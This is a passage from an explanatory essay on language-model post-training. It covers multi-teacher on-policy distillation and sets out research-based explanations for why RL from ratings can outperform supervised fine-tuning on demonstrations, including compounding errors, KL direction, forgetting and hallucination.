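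In January 2026, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, proposed a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train the specialists, usually with SFT and then RL. The final model, or student, writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of task serves as its teacher. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with those that the teacher gives after the same text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states the loss as

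distillation loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(p ‖ pᵢ),

where p is the student, pᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. If the student gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, that token adds 0.31 to the loss. It adds nothing if the two agree.

In this method, the student learns from its own samples, as in RL, but the teacher shows what it would have written next at every token, as a demonstration does in SFT. A checker, by contrast, gives one number for a whole answer, and the answers in R1's SFT dataset averaged more than 5,000 tokens.

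DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and replaced V3.2's mixed RL stage with this kind of distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with no other training objective. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers and reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so the loss grows when the student misses something the teacher would write. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra went through two rounds, with refreshed teachers in the second.

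*MOPD* (2026) found that a 309B student matched or exceeded its teachers on most benchmarks. But a 30B student's results got worse when the researchers gave it a stronger mathematics teacher that had not been trained from the same starting point. In one version of the method, training collapsed after about 18 steps and two scores fell from about 52 and 65 to below 1. R1's written answers, by contrast, had improved models from other developers. A student can copy a finished answer from almost any source, but a teacher whose habits differ greatly from the student's may give poor guidance on text the student wrote.

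Training a student to match a teacher also does not directly reward it for surpassing the teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5's training therefore adds a reward for the final outcome. The teachers include a frozen copy of the student, which limits drift on some prompts much as a KL penalty does.

Other developers have not reported adopting the method. Microsoft combined three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1 through SFT on their answers, then trained it with more RL. Lambert and Timbers consider this approach closer to R1's. Kimi K2.5 uses SFT followed by RL on text and images together. GLM-5 uses successive RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general requests.

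### What remains of the 2022 order

InstructGPT was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning (RL) using a reward model trained on human comparisons. Most of these recipes still start with SFT, although R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 went straight from a pretrained model to RL. The demonstrations increasingly come from other models, and a later round of SFT often trains a model on outputs from RL-trained models. RL is also still used, much of it with checkable rewards, and specialist models are often trained separately.

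The reward model has changed most. R1 briefly used one trained on comparisons from another model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing reward models that output a single score with a language model that judges answers against written criteria. DeepSeek trains the same network to write answers and to judge them, and says that this needs very few human annotations. However, a network that judges its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made in writing them.

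People's written answers remain useful for tasks that have no reliable reward. For these tasks, Guo and colleagues had people help create SFT examples and ran only hundreds of steps of RL. OpenAI had done nearly the opposite in 2022, relying on people's rankings to improve open-ended answers beyond what its demonstrations had taught.

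## Why ratings can improve on demonstrations

Each row of the table compares a model trained on judgements with a supervised baseline.

| Case | Judgements and method | Supervised baseline | Result against the baseline | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Up to 60,000 four-way choices; RL | SFT on Reddit users' summaries | Preferred on 97% of posts | Labellers rewarded copying |
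| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons; PPO | SFT on Reddit users' summaries | Top marks for 45% of summaries, against 20% | The demonstrations were free and often poor |
| WebGPT | About 16,000 comparisons; RL or best-of-64 | SFT on 6,209 demonstrations | Preferred 58% (RL) or 68% (best-of-64) of the time | Extra labels, and 64 attempts per question |
| Book passages | 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons; RL | SFT on the same total number of labels | Equal with 10,000 labels, better with 20,000 | Very few training runs |
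| InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings; PPO | SFT on about 13,000 demonstrations | Preferred 73.4% of the time | Extra data, mostly on customers' prompts |
| FeedME | Samples rated 7 out of 7; SFT | None published | Unknown | No ablation |
| GopherCite | 33,242 comparisons; RL | SFT on approved samples | Approval about 10 points higher | A deliberately short SFT stage |
| AlpacaFarm, PPO | 10,000 comparisons; PPO | SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | Win rate of 55%, against 44% | Longer answers |
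| AlpacaFarm, binary FeedME | The preferred answers from the same comparisons; SFT | SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | Win rate of 38%, against 44% | A very weak filter |
| GPT-4 as critic, 2024 | GPT-4's comparisons; DPO | SFT on GPT-4's answers | Equal or worse | No human judges |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 2025 | Automatic checks; RL | SFT on R1's dataset | 47% on AIME 2024, against 73% | A much larger teacher |

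In the last two rows, where strong models wrote the demonstrations, training on judgements did only as well as training on demonstrations, or worse. It helped in most of the other cases, but the model had usually learned from extra labels too, so the results alone don't show why it improved. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true.

### Judging is easier than writing

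One explanation is that judging answers is easier than writing them. The Llama 2 team argued that people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Judging is also faster: a labeller working on books took 3.6 times as long to write a demonstration as to make a comparison. On this explanation, a network also needs fewer examples to learn to score answers than to learn to write them.

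Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested the computational version in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A developer can fit a language model directly to a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO does (offline training), or train a reward model on them and use it to score the language model's new samples (online training). The reward model learned only from those comparisons, so the new samples add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the language model and the reward model can express exactly the same rewards, both methods produce the same model. Yet in practice, online training usually does better.

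They reproduced this gap with the Reddit comparisons from 2020 and Pythia, a family of small open models. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used DPO for both routes. The offline model was trained on the human comparisons. For the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

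Several other explanations fitted the results poorly. Both versions were trained for the same number of steps, so extra training wasn't the cause. Generating samples for almost three times as many prompts barely helped. Online training still improved on an offline model even when all the comparisons came from one narrow source, the SFT model's own summaries.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the procedure for writing one. On their account, a network can learn this rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that score well under it. As evidence, they found that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than one built from a language model's token probabilities, though both used the same data and starting network. Reward models much smaller than the summarizing model also chose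 its best summaries about as well as reward models of equal size.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two tests fit this prediction. Online training added only about 1 point when the task was to write a two-word summary, and nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. To judge by ROUGE-L, a network effectively has to be able to produce the reference summary, so judging is no easier than writing.

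Both tests changed other things as well. Two-word summaries leave little variety to sample from and almost no room for an early mistake to spoil what follows. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. More importantly for the cases in the table, both experiments test two ways of using comparisons, and neither tests comparisons against better demonstrations.

Ratings do not always teach more than demonstrations. When GPT-4 taught other models, its answers helped at least as much as its comparisons, perhaps because GPT-4 can write answers about as good as the ones it prefers. The case for ratings is strongest when the available writers can recognise better answers than they can write, but the time-limited judges in Wen and colleagues' study often could not recognise the better answers.

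The human version of the argument applies fully to filtered fine-tuning, since FeedME's labellers only had to recognise an answer that deserved a rating of 7. The computational version applies when a reward model does the filtering, as in Llama 2's rounds. As OpenAI described it, FeedME had no reward model, so it could train models only on samples that people had read.

### Errors that compound

SFT trains a model to predict each token after text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use the model continues text it wrote itself. One mistake can leave it continuing a kind of text that wasn't in the demonstrations, which makes further mistakes more likely.

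Suppose a model has a chance ε of slipping at each token while its text still resembles the demonstrations, and in the worst case gets every token wrong from then on. The expected number of wrong tokens in an answer of length T is

Σₜ (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ), or about εT²/2 when εT is small.

Suppose a model trained on demonstrations has a probability ε = 0.001 of making its first mistake at each token, and every token after that mistake is also wrong. On average, it would produce 4.9 wrong tokens in a 100-token output and 18.8 in a 200-token output, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. Training a model on its own samples gives it practice in continuing after its own mistakes.

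Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found some support for this in a card game where the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. After each failed attempt, a program reported the error and the model could try again. They then tested the model on changed rules. With the same amount of computation, RL improved that test score by 0.5 points when the model was allowed one attempt per problem and by 6.0 points when it was allowed ten.

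Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument carries over to ordinary text, because a language model cannot take back a bad token. It can write a correction, though, as R1-Zero learned to do. Distillation from R1 is harder to reconcile with the worst case, because training a 32B model to copy R1's answers worked better than training it with RL, even though the answers averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Those answers often included R1's checks and corrections, so they may also have demonstrated how to recover from mistakes.

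### Covering the target or committing to part of it

On-policy data also changes which errors a model makes when it can't match its target exactly. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ model), and RLHF minimises the reverse, KL(model ‖ target). Suppose a question has two good answers, each with a target probability of 0.49, and a muddled mixture of the two has a probability of 0.02. A network with limited capacity might have to either spread its probability broadly enough to cover both good answers or concentrate it on one of them.

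| | Target | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Second good answer | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Muddled answer | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The broad model scores better on forward KL because the narrow one almost never gives the second good answer, but the narrow model scores better on reverse KL because the broad one gives the muddled answer 40% of the time. A person who sees one answer per question would also prefer the narrow model, although it has lost most of its variety.

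Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argue that the direction matters even when the network could match the target, because developers stop training before it gets there. When a model can adjust the score of each answer separately, one small training step changes log p(y) in proportion to

forward KL: target(y) − p(y)

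reverse KL: p(y) · (log(target(y)/p(y)) + KL(p ‖ target)),

apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. If a model gives three answers equal probability and their targets are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, a step on reverse KL separates the best from the worst about 2.5 times as much as an equal step on forward KL. But the factor p(y) in the second formula means that reverse KL barely moves an answer the model almost never gives. For an answer like D in the earlier example, forward KL on a demonstration is much faster.

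In experiments, the benefit of fresh samples depended on how often the model already wrote the kind of answer being rewarded. When Tajwar and colleagues rewarded very short answers, which were rare, PPO learned faster from frequent small batches of new samples than from large batches that went stale. When they rewarded answers of average length, which were common, freshness made little difference, and plain supervised training on preferred answers did as well as DPO. Fresh samples also helped on AlpacaFarm's instructions, as scored by a reward model used in place of human raters.

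Filtered fine-tuning can therefore minimise either a forward or a reverse KL divergence. Tajwar and colleagues show that SFT minimises a forward KL divergence when it trains on a fixed set of selected answers, as binary FeedME does, and a reverse one when it trains on selected answers that the current model has just written. SuperHF fits the reverse case because it constantly resamples, while OpenAI's FeedME fits the forward case because it uses a fixed set of samples from earlier models.

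### Generalisation under new rules

Chu and colleagues make the best-known claim that the two methods teach different things. They first trained an 11B Llama model with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT. In a card game, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". The prompt always included the rules.

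| Task under the changed rule | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures are success rates for the card game and single-step accuracy for navigation. The gains from RL in the card game are small, and the most striking result is the collapse after more SFT. RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without initial SFT, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. When RL started from a model with too much SFT, it couldn't restore performance under the new rule.

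*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the collapse mostly to unchanging prompts. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can learn to ignore the rule without doing worse in training. When the prompts varied and the demonstrations included worked reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded RL on the paper's decision-making tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process images. It also looks for the cause in the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

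*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a more limited conclusion using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, RL generalises to any new mixture of problem types, while SFT does so only for methods that its demonstrations use often enough. With K methods, each must account for at least 1/log K of the training answers. The collapse that Chu and colleagues found therefore seems to come from narrow demonstrations rather than from SFT in general. RL may still require less careful data selection, because the model's own samples supply some of the variety.

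### Keeping old skills

Training on ratings can also produce a better model because the model loses less of its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with dozens of settings for each. When RL and SFT models performed equally well on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier scores on unrelated tests, while the SFT models lost much more.

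They trace this to how far each method moves the model. Take the earlier example of a model that solves a problem by a clear method in 10% of attempts and by a clumsy one in 30%, where filtering leaves shares of 25% and 75%. The KL divergence of this mixture from the starting model is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Demonstrations that all use the clear method would move the model further, to a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30. In general, for any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

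KL(q ‖ p₀) = KL(q ‖ filtered p₀) − log(share of p₀'s answers that are correct).

The first term on the right is zero only when q is the filtered distribution, so filtering a model's own samples is the smallest change that makes the model always correct. Demonstrations can shift the model towards someone else's method, even when its own works equally well.

The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. In the image task, the researchers could calculate the correct labelling closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did, so RL itself wasn't essential to limiting forgetting.

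A four-way test on the science questions separated two features of RL, the use of fresh samples from the model and the use of wrong answers. GRPO uses both, and SFT on outside demonstrations uses neither. SFT on the model's own correct samples, refreshed throughout training, uses only fresh samples. SimPO, trained on outside answers, uses only wrong answers. The two methods with fresh samples behaved alike and forgot less, while SimPO resembled SFT on outside demonstrations. Repeatedly filtering the model's own samples can therefore preserve old skills as well as RL does.

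Later work supports the difference in forgetting more than the explanation for it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, and that SFT caused less forgetting when it used samples from an RL model. But across its models and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was only 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model kept more of its earlier skill than an SFT model even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

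The choice of demonstrations also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to train a Gemma model and a Qwen3 model on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model showed forgetting on a much wider range of tests than the Qwen3 model, whose original outputs were presumably closer to the teacher's. The Qwen3 model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model that SFT on new data alone eventually erases an old behaviour, but that mixing in old examples preserves it in a proportion equal to their share of the data.

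In InstructGPT, plain PPO lost more than SFT on four of the five public benchmarks described earlier, despite a KL penalty, which counts against any general claim that RL forgets less. One difference from Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments is the reward. They used a pass-or-fail check, so a correct answer could not score any higher. A reward model trained on rankings can score one good answer above another, so training can keep changing the model even after its answers are good.

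### Learning from bad answers

Training a model on a good answer can also make a bad one more likely, because two answers to the same prompt often share most of their words and style. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one eight times as likely, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rise by only 25%. Tajwar and colleagues found on two datasets that SFT on the preferred answers also raised the probability of the rejected ones.

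Goldberg gives a theoretical reason why rejected answers are useful. A careless demonstrator can leave out the examples that would correct a learner's wrong idea. For instance, if every demonstrated recipe happens to be vegetarian, the learner can't tell whether meat is forbidden or just absent. A learner that can try an answer and be told it is wrong does not depend on the demonstrator's choice of examples.

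Tajwar and colleagues provide the most direct experimental evidence, using an artificial task with a known reward. They took SFT on the best of n fixed samples and added a term that lowered the probability of the worse samples. This change alone brought its performance close to that of IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO also beat SFT trained on preferred answers when the starting model was unlikely to produce the best answers. Using both rejected answers and fresh samples worked better than using either alone.

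Rejected answers help only if the choice of what to reject contains information. Swamy and colleagues consider a method called SPIN, which treats each demonstration as preferred and the model's own sample as rejected. In a simple version of it, the rejected samples have no effect on average. The average push from the model's own samples is

Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Lowering every sample equally often is the same as doing nothing, and the method reduces to SFT. A person or a checker has to say which samples are worse than others.

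Training a model to make rejected answers less likely also carries a risk, because it can make preferred answers less likely too. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of both answers in a pair when they trained a 1.4B model on AlpacaFarm's data. When they used a 7B model and pairs whose answers differed more, the preferred answer became more likely, as intended.

This explanation concerns learning a new skill, so it is compatible with the four-way test in *RL's Razor*, where wrong answers made no difference to forgetting old ones. In the counting task of *Is it RL or Data?*, GRPO beat SFT on the model's own correct answers by 8 to 11 points with the same prompts and number of samples. GRPO also weights correct answers differently, so wrong answers may not account for the whole gap. Learning from wrong answers is the only explanation that cannot apply to filtered fine-tuning,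 which discards every answer below the cutoff. FeedME's labellers could have rated an answer 1 or 6 with the same result.

### Teaching a model to guess

John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who worked on PPO and InstructGPT, argued in a 2023 talk that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up, and Goldberg sets out the argument in writing. When a demonstration answers a factual question, SFT teaches the model to retrieve the fact if it learned it in pretraining. If it didn't, SFT still trains it to produce a confident answer. At best, the model memorises that one fact, and at worst it learns a general habit of inventing plausible names and dates. The demonstrator can't avoid this, because nobody knows exactly which facts the model contains.

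With RL, the model produces its own answer and loses reward if it is wrong, so guessing should become less common. This depends on the reward, however. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs w. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays only when

p − w(1 − p) > 0, or p > w/(1 + w).

With w = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With w = 0, as in DeepSeek's accuracy reward for mathematics and code, abstaining never improves its score. Goldberg suggests a scale like this, with a strong penalty for wrong answers, but warns that it is hard to get right. It also needs a scorer who can tell when an answer is wrong.

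Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the part of the argument about SFT. They first checked which factual questions a pretrained model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on datasets with different proportions of questions it couldn't answer. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. Its wrong answers to other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned. Stopping training early prevented most of this increase.

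Several commenters on Goldberg's post objected that if training updates the whole network, a demonstration adds the missing fact, just as pretraining does. Gekhman and colleagues' model did eventually learn the new facts, but learning them made its other answers worse. Their experiment didn't test RL, so it doesn't show that ratings would have done better.

Another reader pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT model made things up less often than its PPO models. This is weaker evidence against Goldberg's argument than it seems, because the argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory, and those figures come from tasks where the prompt supplied all the information. TruthfulQA is a closer test, but its results don't fit the argument well either. Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers there were uninformative, which suggests that the model often avoided committing itself,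 not that it had learned to guess.

Filtered fine-tuning avoids much of the problem if the samples come from the model being trained. Suppose the model has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time. Demonstrations for all 100 would include 40 facts the model hasn't learned. A perfect filter on one sample per question would keep 64 answers on average, and only 4 of them would be correct guesses. Training would still reinforce those 4 guesses and wouldn't penalize the 36 wrong ones, so filtering encourages guessing less than demonstrations do but doesn't teach the model to stop. FeedME benefited less from this because it also trained on human demonstrations and on samples from other models, which may have contained facts the new model hadn't learned.
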